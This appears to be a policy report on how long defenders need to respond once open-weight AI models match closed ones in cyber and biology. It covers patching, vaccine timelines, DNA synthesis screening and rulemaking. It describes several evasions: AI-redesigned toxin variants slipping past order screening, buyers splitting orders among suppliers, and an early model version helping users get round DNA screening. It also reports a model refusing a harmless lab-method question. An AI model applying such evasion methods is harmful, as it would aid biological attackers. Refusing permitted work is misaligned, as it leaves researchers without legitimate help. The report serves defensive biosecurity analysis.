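An owner who cannot patch a system in time can make it harder to reach. Taking a server off the public internet is often the quickest way. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's guidance tells agencies to begin containment 6 to 24 hours after CISA lists an urgent flaw, and that removing a system from the internet can change the repair deadline. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that Britain's NCSC recommends reducing the exposure of administrators' login pages, old systems and equipment that controls physical processes. Disconnection works well for a pump controller that nobody needs to reach from outside, but not for a website where patients book appointments.

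When a system has to stay online, its owners can protect it with a virtual patch, a filter that blocks requests resembling a known attack. They can often install one within hours and without restarting the system. The flaw remains, however, so an attacker who words the request differently may get through, as attackers did during the Log4j crisis by disguising the text that triggered the flaw. An AI model could easily produce such variations, so a virtual patch is best treated as a way to gain days or weeks.

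Owners can also divide a network into parts, so that someone who breaks into one machine cannot easily reach the rest. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends isolating the systems that manage virtual machines and keeping a separate environment for recovery, because ransomware groups now destroy backups to force victims to pay. Separate backups limit the damage even if an attacker uses a flaw that nobody knew about.

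Dividing a network may be especially useful against open-weight models, which are weaker at long attacks than at single exploits. Each barrier between parts of the network adds steps at which a model can fail. This advantage is probably temporary, since the strongest closed models already get much further than open-weight models in AISI's simulated attack.

The firewalls and gateways that isolate old machines can have flaws too. Qualys' 52 cases include products from Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Citrix, and attackers used most of the flaws in these devices before anyone disclosed them. Many such devices cannot run ordinary monitoring software. Mandiant found that intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for an average of 393 days. Isolation works best with several barriers that run different software, so that a flaw in one does not by itself expose the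 old machine behind it.

Of these measures, only retiring old systems permanently lowers f, the share that never gets an update. The NCSC advises organisations to replace systems that can no longer receive updates or to add other safeguards, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Staff can switch off an unused server in a day, but to replace a hospital scanner or a plant's control system, the owner has to secure a budget, buy and install the equipment, and train staff. An owner who started in April 2026 would have had little chance of finishing by the end of August.

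## Developing and delivering vaccines and drugs

During the open-weight lag, a software company can search its own code for the flaws attackers are likely to use and repair them in advance. Vaccine developers cannot do the same for a new disease, because they need to know which pathogen (virus or other microbe) causes it before they can design a vaccine. If someone uses an open-weight model to create an unfamiliar pathogen, work on the vaccine starts only after the attack, when the lag is over. The fastest vaccine development so far took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to an authorisation based on a large trial. About two more years passed before a quarter of people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

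### From an unknown pathogen to a vaccinated population

Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment used against a disease or biological attack. To make a vaccine, scientists isolate the pathogen and read its genome, which can take only days once doctors have noticed an unusual illness. They then choose a part of the pathogen for the immune system to recognise, build a candidate vaccine around it and test the candidate in animals.

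Human trials usually have three phases. Phase I checks safety in a few dozen volunteers, and phase II looks for the right dose in several hundred. In phase III, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see which group falls ill more often. A regulator then reviews the results, and in an emergency it can authorise a vaccine before completing a full licensing review. Factories have to make the doses and check every batch, and clinics have to store them and persuade people to get vaccinated.

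Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, studied vaccine projects under way between 1998 and 2009 and found that the average vaccine took 10.71 years to develop, counting from the start of laboratory and animal work. *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* gives averages of 8 to 18.5 years. Times for individual vaccines vary even more, from 4 years for mumps to 15 for rotavirus and 28 for chickenpox, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*.

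Developers normally finish one phase before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail. *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa* puts the average vaccine's chance of reaching the market at 6 per cent. Candidates that reach human trials have better odds. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an analysis of trials from 2000 to 2015 in which about a third of the infectious-disease vaccines that entered phase I won approval.

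A government in a hurry can pay for several candidates at once. If each has a probability p of success and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of n candidates works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has a one-in-three chance of success, six candidates give a 91 per cent chance of at least one success. If each has a 6 per cent chance, it takes 38 candidates to reach 90 per cent. These figures assume that candidates succeed or fail independently, but real candidates aimed at the same part of a virus tend to succeed or fail together.

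### COVID-19

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of their vaccine | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | A volunteer receives the first dose of it | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin their large trials | 198 |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
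| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| Mid-2021 | About half of people in high-income countries have had a dose | About 540 |
| End of 2021 | Fewer than 10 per cent of people in low-income countries have had one | About 720 |
| Early 2023 | About a quarter of people in low-income countries have had one | About 1,100 |

China and Russia had approved vaccines earlier in 2020, before phase III results were available. In August 2020, *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* still described a timeline of 12 to 18 months as highly optimistic.

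Human trials took 238 of the 326 days, counting from the first volunteer to the first phase III results. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine 23 days after those results. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so faster design, where AI is most often expected to help, would have saved very little time. It might save much more for diseases such as HIV and tuberculosis, because scientists still do not know what an effective vaccine should target.

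Phase III is hard to shorten because researchers have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and based their final analysis on 170 cases. They got those cases quickly because the virus was spreading fast. Developers also saved time by overlapping the phases, and governments paid factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

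The two-day design depended on years of earlier work. Scientists had learned from research on two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, to target the spike protein on the virus's surface. By 2017 a US team had found that changing two of the protein's building blocks held it in the shape that the immune system most needs to recognise. Both Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used that change in their vaccines.

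Both vaccines also relied on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to modify RNA so that it causes less inflammation, and drug companies had learned to deliver RNA inside tiny particles of fat. Together these methods form a platform, a way of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new pathogen mainly by changing the genetic sequence. Counted from the 2005 discovery, the mRNA vaccines took 15 years to develop, which is within the usual range. Developers would not have the same head start against a pathogen from a family that nobody had studied.

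Authorisation on day 326 falls just within the long lag of 12 months, but coverage does not fit any of the three lags. Rich countries had reserved most of the early doses. Many poorer countries were relying on a manufacturer in India, and India restricted exports in spring 2021 during its own epidemic. Supply later improved, but clinics lacked staff and cold storage, and fewer people wanted the vaccine. Coverage in low-income countries levelled off at about a third.

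Drugs reached patients faster when they already existed. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, and results announced 89 days later showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Pfizer's antiviral Paxlovid was a new drug, although the company's chemists started from a compound designed against SARS. US regulators authorised Paxlovid 711 days after the publication of the genome.

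### Ebola

Scientists at a Canadian government laboratory reported in 2005 that one dose of their Ebola vaccine protected monkeys. Large human trials began nine years later. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* notes that such vaccines are likely to have few buyers and are difficult to test.

The World Health Organization announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. A year later, researchers began a vaccine trial there. They vaccinated each patient's contacts, and those contacts' own contacts, either immediately or after three weeks. In July 2015 they reported that nobody vaccinated immediately had developed Ebola ten or more days after the injection. By then the epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, was receding.

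The European Commission licensed the Ebola vaccine in November 2019, five years and eight months after the WHO's announcement. That date overstates the delay, because health workers had already given the vaccine to roughly 250,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo under special rules for unlicensed products. *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* cites Ebola as a remarkable case of accelerated development, which was a fair description before COVID-19.

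The licensed vaccine protects against only one species of Ebola virus. When another species, Sudan virus, broke out in Uganda in September 2022, doses of an experimental vaccine arrived 79 days after the government declared the outbreak. By then, there were no new patients whose contacts could join a trial. When Sudan virus returned in January 2025, Uganda started vaccinating people in a trial four days after declaring the outbreak, because the doses and the trial plan were already in place. The outbreak was probably too small to show whether the vaccine worked, but preparation cut the delay by 75 days without any advance in vaccine science.

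### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, drugs and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), by that deadline regulators should have approved accurate rapid tests and authorised an initial drug treatment and a vaccine for emergency use, and manufacturers should be ready to produce the vaccine at scale. The Secretariat is a temporary body that tracks the mission until March 2027.

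The mission's 100-day count can start late. Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic* reports that the count begins when the WHO declares an international emergency. For COVID-19, it did so on 30 January 2020, so the first vaccine took 307 days by this count. For Ebola, the WHO declared an emergency 138 days after it announced the outbreak, so the count would have left out more time than the mission allows. The Secretariat also writes of 100 days from the "identification" of a threat, which could start the count much earlier.

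The target also leaves out delivery. A vaccine could meet it even if nobody outside the trials had received a dose by day 100. In the COVID-19 timeline, everything after 2 December 2020 falls outside the mission, including the two years that low-income countries took to reach a quarter of their people.

The Secretariat's January 2026 report calls the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". In the year it reviewed, only three vaccine candidates for its priority diseases moved to a later phase of trials. The Ebola and Rift Valley fever candidates entered phase II, and the mpox candidate entered phase III. Drugs are further behind. Few candidates are in the middle stages of testing, and several, including remdesivir, have dropped out. The systems for starting a rapid response are also largely untested.

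Funding for research on COVID-19 fell by 18 per cent in the 2024 financial year, to $1.5 billion. Funding for the other priority diseases fell by 29 per cent, though part of that drop reflects a change in who answered the survey. Spending on adaptable platforms rose by 21 per cent, but in August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. The United States had been the largest funder for all but three of the diseases, so few others could make up the difference.

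Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet the WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning system. A new coalition for developing antiviral drugs was due to start in 2026, with limited funding.

### What defenders can prepare within a year

Defenders can learn from a closed model that biological attacks are becoming easier, but not which pathogen an attacker will use. They can store vaccines and drugs for known threats such as smallpox and anthrax. For other threats, they can use the lag to prepare measures that work against many pathogens, or that shorten the response once someone has identified the pathogen.

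| Preparation | What a year can probably deliver | What probably takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Reusable respirators for essential workers | Respirators for a whole population |
| Indoor air | Portable filters in clinics, care homes and schools | New ventilation in most existing buildings |
| Early detection | Regular sampling of wastewater in large cities and airports | Reliable detection in countries with few laboratories |
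| Trials | Agreed trial plans and stored doses of existing candidates | Permanent trial networks in most countries |
| Factories | Conversion of an existing plant | A new plant with trained staff |
| Platforms | Further trials of candidates that already exist | Tested prototype vaccines for most families of viruses |

The experience of 2020 supports several of these estimates. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national wastewater programme in September 2020, eight months after the coronavirus genome was published. BioNTech agreed to buy an existing drug factory in Marburg, Germany, the same month and was making vaccine there by February 2021. By contrast, Moderna began building a new plant in England in 2023 and opened it in 2025.

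Buying equipment is quick only if manufacturers have spare capacity. In the early months of COVID-19, hospitals around the world competed for too few masks, so a government that orders before an emergency should get more for its money. Stockpiles also need upkeep. In 2020, some US states received expired masks from the federal stockpile.

Respirators and air filters are especially valuable because they can slow an epidemic while developers are still working on a vaccine. If cases double every 30 days, they grow about 1,900-fold in the 326 days that the first COVID-19 vaccine took, but only about 10-fold in 100 days. If respirators and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to 60 days, cases grow about 43-fold in 326 days and 3-fold in 100. No real epidemic grows this steadily for this long, because people change their behaviour and survivors become immune. But the example shows that equipment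 a government can buy within a year could achieve much of what a far faster vaccine would.

### Open-weight models and biology

The closed models that open-weight developers are trying to match are already strong in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says leading models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, finds that scores on the group's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests, have risen with successive generations of models.

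No published study seems to have measured the open-weight lag in biology as carefully as AISI and CAISI measured it for cyber skills. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* says that closed models are ahead by around four months, but it does not show how it reached that figure or say that it applies only to biology, so the figure may be the general lag. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the research group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. This finding is the closest to a separate estimate for biology, but it is imprecise.

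SecureBio calculates its index with the same method as Epoch AI's general one, so it could in principle use the index to estimate such a lag. But some newer closed models score below older ones because they decline dangerous questions, so an open-weight model could appear to have caught up when it had only answered more of the test. A fair comparison would require testing closed models with their safeguards switched off.

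Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even after OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats, it did worse than o3, which was 111 days older. The lag for gpt-oss on these tasks was therefore at least 111 days, but open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

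As a precaution, OpenAI had already begun treating a stronger closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model could do so. ChatGPT Agent came out in July 2025, so even a 12-month lag would have ended in July 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched the general ability of a closed model five months newer than ChatGPT Agent. If biological skill has kept pace with general ability, open-weight models have probably already reached this level of risk. Defenders had enough time to buy respirators and filters, but for part of that time the largest funder of vaccine research was cancelling projects.

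Safeguards differ more clearly than capabilities do. For its BioTIER test, SecureBio had 15 specialists write 542 questions, of which a model open to the general public should refuse 398 and answer 144. The most cautious of the 52 models tested refused almost all of the 398, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result does not show how useful they would be.

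Developers of closed models can repair weak safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening of DNA orders when its separate safety filters were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version before the public release in November. The new version refused every request in the test. Z.ai cannot repair copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

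Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. In September 2026 a researcher asked several models a harmless question about a laboratory method that sequences the genetic material in a patient's sample to help identify infections, including new diseases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, according to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). A molecular biologist scored the answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85 per cent each, and the answer from the closed Claude Opus 5 at 75 per cent. One question scored by one judge cannot establish which models are better at biology. In SecureBio's larger test, nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions.

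It is also unclear how well any of these scores predict real danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the methods for evaluating misuse immature and often opaque, and notes that automated tests capture little of the trial and error in a real attempt. SecureBio points out that a biological attacker still has to acquire materials, find equipment and make the procedures work. That probably makes the adoption delay, u, longer than for software. Defenders also have a chance to stop an attack after the weights are public, because some materials come from commercial suppliers that can refuse an order.

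## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Suppliers can refuse to sell synthetic DNA to a would-be attacker. In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers found that AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that suppliers use to screen orders, and a first fix was ready within two weeks. Getting every supplier to screen orders has been far slower. The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, and as of December 2026 no country appears to have a law in force that requires all suppliers to do it.

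### How suppliers check an order

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually needs the DNA that encodes it. The scientist sends the sequence to a synthesis company, which builds the DNA and ships it, often within days. A company that screens orders checks both the sequence and the customer before building the DNA.

Screening software compares each ordered sequence with a database of genes from dangerous microbes and toxins, and flags close matches for a person to review. Governments control these organisms and toxins by name and don't publish lists of their sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), therefore took on compiling a shared database, which a separate body took over in 2025.

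Screening software has to compare proteins as well as DNA. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and several three-letter groups encode the same amino acid, the building block of proteins. Two DNA sequences can therefore differ considerably and still produce the same protein. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the biosecurity non-profit IBBIS recalled that biologists began rewriting DNA this way for a harmless reason, to make genes work better in other organisms. Suppliers that had compared only DNA then had to compare proteins too.

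*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the customer check, which covers the buyer's identity, the institution and whether the stated purpose is plausible. It lets the supplier stop a suspicious order even when the screening software finds nothing. It also lets a vaccine laboratory obtain a dangerous sequence that it has good reason to study.

A supplier can screen for every pathogen in the database at once, so unlike a vaccine developer, it doesn't need to know which one an attacker will choose. It can start screening years before anyone plans an attack, so the recognition delay, r, can in principle be strongly negative. Alexanian adds that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which gives defenders a physical checkpoint that software lacks.

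### Repairing the software

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes a flaw in this screening and how it was repaired. AI design tools can propose a new sequence of amino acids that should fold into the same shape as a known protein. Shape largely determines what a protein does, so a redesigned toxin might still work even though its sequence no longer resembles anything in the screening database.

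Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI tools to design thousands of variants of the toxin ricin, entirely on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software. Up to 100 per cent escaped detection, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

| Date | Event | Time since discovery |
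|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the flaw | 0 |
| One to two weeks later | Screening companies have a first fix | 1–2 weeks |
| About July 2024 | The team tells IGSC members about the flaw and the updated software | 9 months |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint | 14 months |
| October 2025 | Science publishes the study | 24 months |

After the first fix, the software could catch redesigned ricin. To test it on other proteins, the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 toxins and viral proteins. The Science news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reported that one tool missed more than 75 per cent of the potential toxins before the updates. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to keep their function.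 Because the first figure is for one weak tool and the second is an average, the typical improvement was smaller than comparing them would suggest.

Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that it took 10 months to develop the general fix and distribute it to suppliers. The team spent most of the remaining time deciding what it could safely publish. It withheld the redesigned sequences and the code, and IBBIS now vets researchers who ask for them.

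The open-weight lag gave defenders no time, because the design tools were already open source when Horvitz and Wittmann tried them. With L at zero, the window is u − r, so defenders had to rely on attackers being slow. Attackers seem to have been very slow. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at Twist and chairs the IGSC, said "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Keeping the flaw secret until the fix was ready probably also helped.

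The danger may also have been smaller than the first results implied. Nobody made the 76,000 proteins, and many might not have worked. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins which suggests that it is hard to use current design tools to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

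The same team tested whether the software could recognise the redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA. Without further changes, two of the four updated tools did so reliably with pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, or letters of DNA. The other two needed new versions, which did better. But the team warns that this kind of software will fail if design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does, regardless of which known sequences it resembles, is not ready for use.

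Diggans would like the study repeated every six months. A repeat should take less than 10 months because the test methods and working relationships now exist. However, a threat that required function-predicting software could take much longer.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In November 2009, the US health department proposed screening guidance, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*. The final version followed in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Around the same time, leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and wrote their own standards, which they updated in 2017. The IGSC now has more than 40 members in 10 countries.

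The government revised its guidance in 2023 but left it voluntary. President Biden's executive order on AI later that year added pressure for something stronger. The White House science office (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. As a condition of federal life-sciences funding, scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screened orders.

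A new executive order on 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger screening.

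The new policy is stricter than the old framework, which relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening software, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. An approved supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

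These requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, the last around 11 October 2027. The 2024 framework had called for screening at 50 nucleotides by October 2026. Replacing that framework has therefore delayed the 50-nucleotide standard by a year, which equals the long lag, even though some screening software could already meet it.

The October 2027 date could also slip. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is certain, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*. Endy still calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

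### What is compulsory in December 2026

Very little screening is compulsory so far. The US policy binds buyers who take federal research money, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explainer published on 30 November, still describes the purchasing rules as taking effect later. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves both groups may choose to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Export controls restrict some shipments of dangerous genetic material, but they don't impose a general duty to screen.

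Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law covering every supplier, pass it early in the session that begins in January 2027, and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that optimistic timetable, writing the rules could take as long as the 12-month open-weight lag, and suppliers would then need time to comply.

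Support for a law requiring screening is unusually broad. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed one, partly because firms that screen have to compete with firms that save money by not screening. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026).

Like the United States, Britain, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would create binding duties for suppliers across the EU, but the European Parliament and the member states must first agree to it.

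### Suppliers that don't screen

The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines will screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

To see how large a gap that would leave, suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen perfectly, the rest don't screen, and a buyer chooses among them at random. The first supplier fills a dangerous order with a probability of 20 per cent. If the buyer can try five suppliers without consequences, the probability that at least one fills the order is

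1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

If the first refusal leads the police to the buyer, the probability stays close to 20 per cent. The reporting rules in the new US policy may therefore matter as much as the number of suppliers that screen. The calculation also assumes that the buyer can't tell which suppliers skip the checks, and preserving that uncertainty is one of Monrad and colleagues' goals.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that a buyer could also divide an order among several suppliers. Each might see too little of it to recognise the danger, however good its software. The eight-year records would help investigators piece such orders together, though probably only after something else had made them suspicious.

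Many suppliers are also outside the reach of US law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep their American customers. This should work for companies that sell to US universities, but a supplier with no American customers would lose nothing by ignoring the rules.

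Cost is becoming a weaker reason not to screen orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents free, automated software that keeps customers' orders confidential, and suggests that it could reassure governments reluctant to burden their own companies. A willing supplier could probably adopt such a system even within the short lag of 3 months. Most of the delay comes from suppliers that are not required to adopt one.

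### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA. Order screening doesn't cover DNA made this way, because the laboratory doesn't have to send each sequence to a supplier. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a partial solution, in which manufacturers vet buyers.

The new US policy will also require DNA synthesis machines bought with federal life-sciences funding to block any job that a NIST-verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. This could be stronger than screening by mail-order suppliers, because a user whose job is blocked can't take it to another company without also finding another machine.

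But the rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in laboratories, according to Wang. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it, so the share of unprotected machines will fall only as owners replace them. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so screening can only be one defence among several.

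### Which stages fit within the lag

| Stage | Time taken | Shortest reference lag it fits |
|---|---|---|
| First fix to the screening software | 1–2 weeks | 3 months |
| General fix, tested and offered to IGSC members | 9–10 months | 12 months |
| US rules for federally funded buyers | 29 months, from the May 2025 order to October 2027 | None |
| Bringing in suppliers that don't screen | More than 16 years since the 2010 guidance, and unfinished | None |

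The second row ends when suppliers could get the updated software. No one seems to have published how many had installed it by a given date. The companies that took part in the study probably installed it quickly, and Diggans said other IGSC members welcomed an off-the-shelf fix.

The time in the last row went on persuasion more than technical work, so it is a poor forecast of how long a determined government would need. The US policy is a better guide, and most of its 29 months went on revising an existing framework. If the government had met its own August 2025 deadline and then allowed the same 340 days, the rules would have been in full force by about July 2026, about 14 months after the order. That is still longer than the 12-month lag, but only by two months.

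## Making rules through legislatures and agencies

The new US policy on buying synthetic DNA will take 29 months to go from executive order to full effect, which is fairly quick for federal rulemaking. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules from the start of official work to publication. They took just over four years on average. A government can order its own agencies to act within days, but imposing a new duty on private companies normally takes longer than even the 12-month lag, unless an agency already has the power to do so.

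### From proposal to enforceable duty

In the EU, the European Commission drafts a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then amend it until they agree on a text. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass a bill before the president can sign it.

Many laws leave the details to an agency, which adds a second procedure. A US agency studies the problem, publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. It then revises the text, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule. A White House office reviews most of the important rules before each publication. That review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Rules with large economic effects then cannot take effect for another 60 days, according to a GAO report.

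Most laws also include a transition period, so that companies can change their products and train staff before inspections and fines begin.

### How long US rules take

GAO picked its 16 rules at random from those that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The quickest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on online forums for shareholders, took 8 months. The slowest, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on the drug information given to doctors, took nearly 14 years. A few very long cases pull up the average, so the median of about 3.4 years is a better guide. Two of the 16 would have fitted within the long lag of 12 months, and none within the middle lag of 6 months.

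About three-fifths of the total time passed before the agencies published a proposal, so abolishing public comment would leave most of the delay in place.

SEC rules took just over a year on average, while FDA rules took seven years. SEC rules did not need White House review at the time, but a review of two and a half months cannot explain a six-year gap. Officials told GAO that complex subjects and changing priorities slowed rules down, and that a deadline set by Congress or a court could speed them up. GAO cautioned that its sample did not represent all rules, and it had to rely on agencies' estimates of when work began.

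Later counts are shorter. In 2016 the campaign group Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took about 2.5 years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). That count starts when a rule first appears on the government's public list of planned rules, so it leaves out earlier work. Rules preceded by an advance notice took more than four years on average, perhaps because agencies use such notices for the hardest subjects.

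The lowest figure comes from the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, which reports a median of 401 days. That median includes 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal, and excluding them raises it to 440 days. Even 401 days is more than a month longer than the 12-month lag, and this figure comes from an article whose title disputes the common view that rulemaking has become rigid and slow.

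### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It entered into force 39 months later, but its duties apply in stages, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 45 |
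| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement | 63 |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material | 67 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that the EU already regulates | 87 |

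The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Parliament voted for the change on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the new law was signed on 8 July (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

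The EU can therefore pass a law within the 12-month lag when it has a fixed deadline, although this law mostly delayed and relaxed existing duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues that the changes were largely cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. The law also created one new prohibition, the ninth in the table, which began to apply 378 days after the Commission proposed the package.

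The EU's duties for general-purpose models matter more here than its high-risk rules, which have little to do with hacking or biological weapons. The duties require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including when they publish the weights. They took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until 2 August 2026. GLM-5.3's weights came out 26 days later. The EU had enforceable rules by then only because it had begun work five years before Mythos Preview.

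### The US incident reporting rule

In 2020 the US government learned that intruders had entered its networks through software from SolarWinds. In 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) explains that the two cases raised fears that voluntary reporting left officials unaware of major attacks. Congress responded with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022.

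Companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Prompt reports could shorten r, the recognition delay, because CISA would learn sooner that attackers had begun using a new method. But the duty does not start until CISA finishes the rule defining which companies and incidents it covers.

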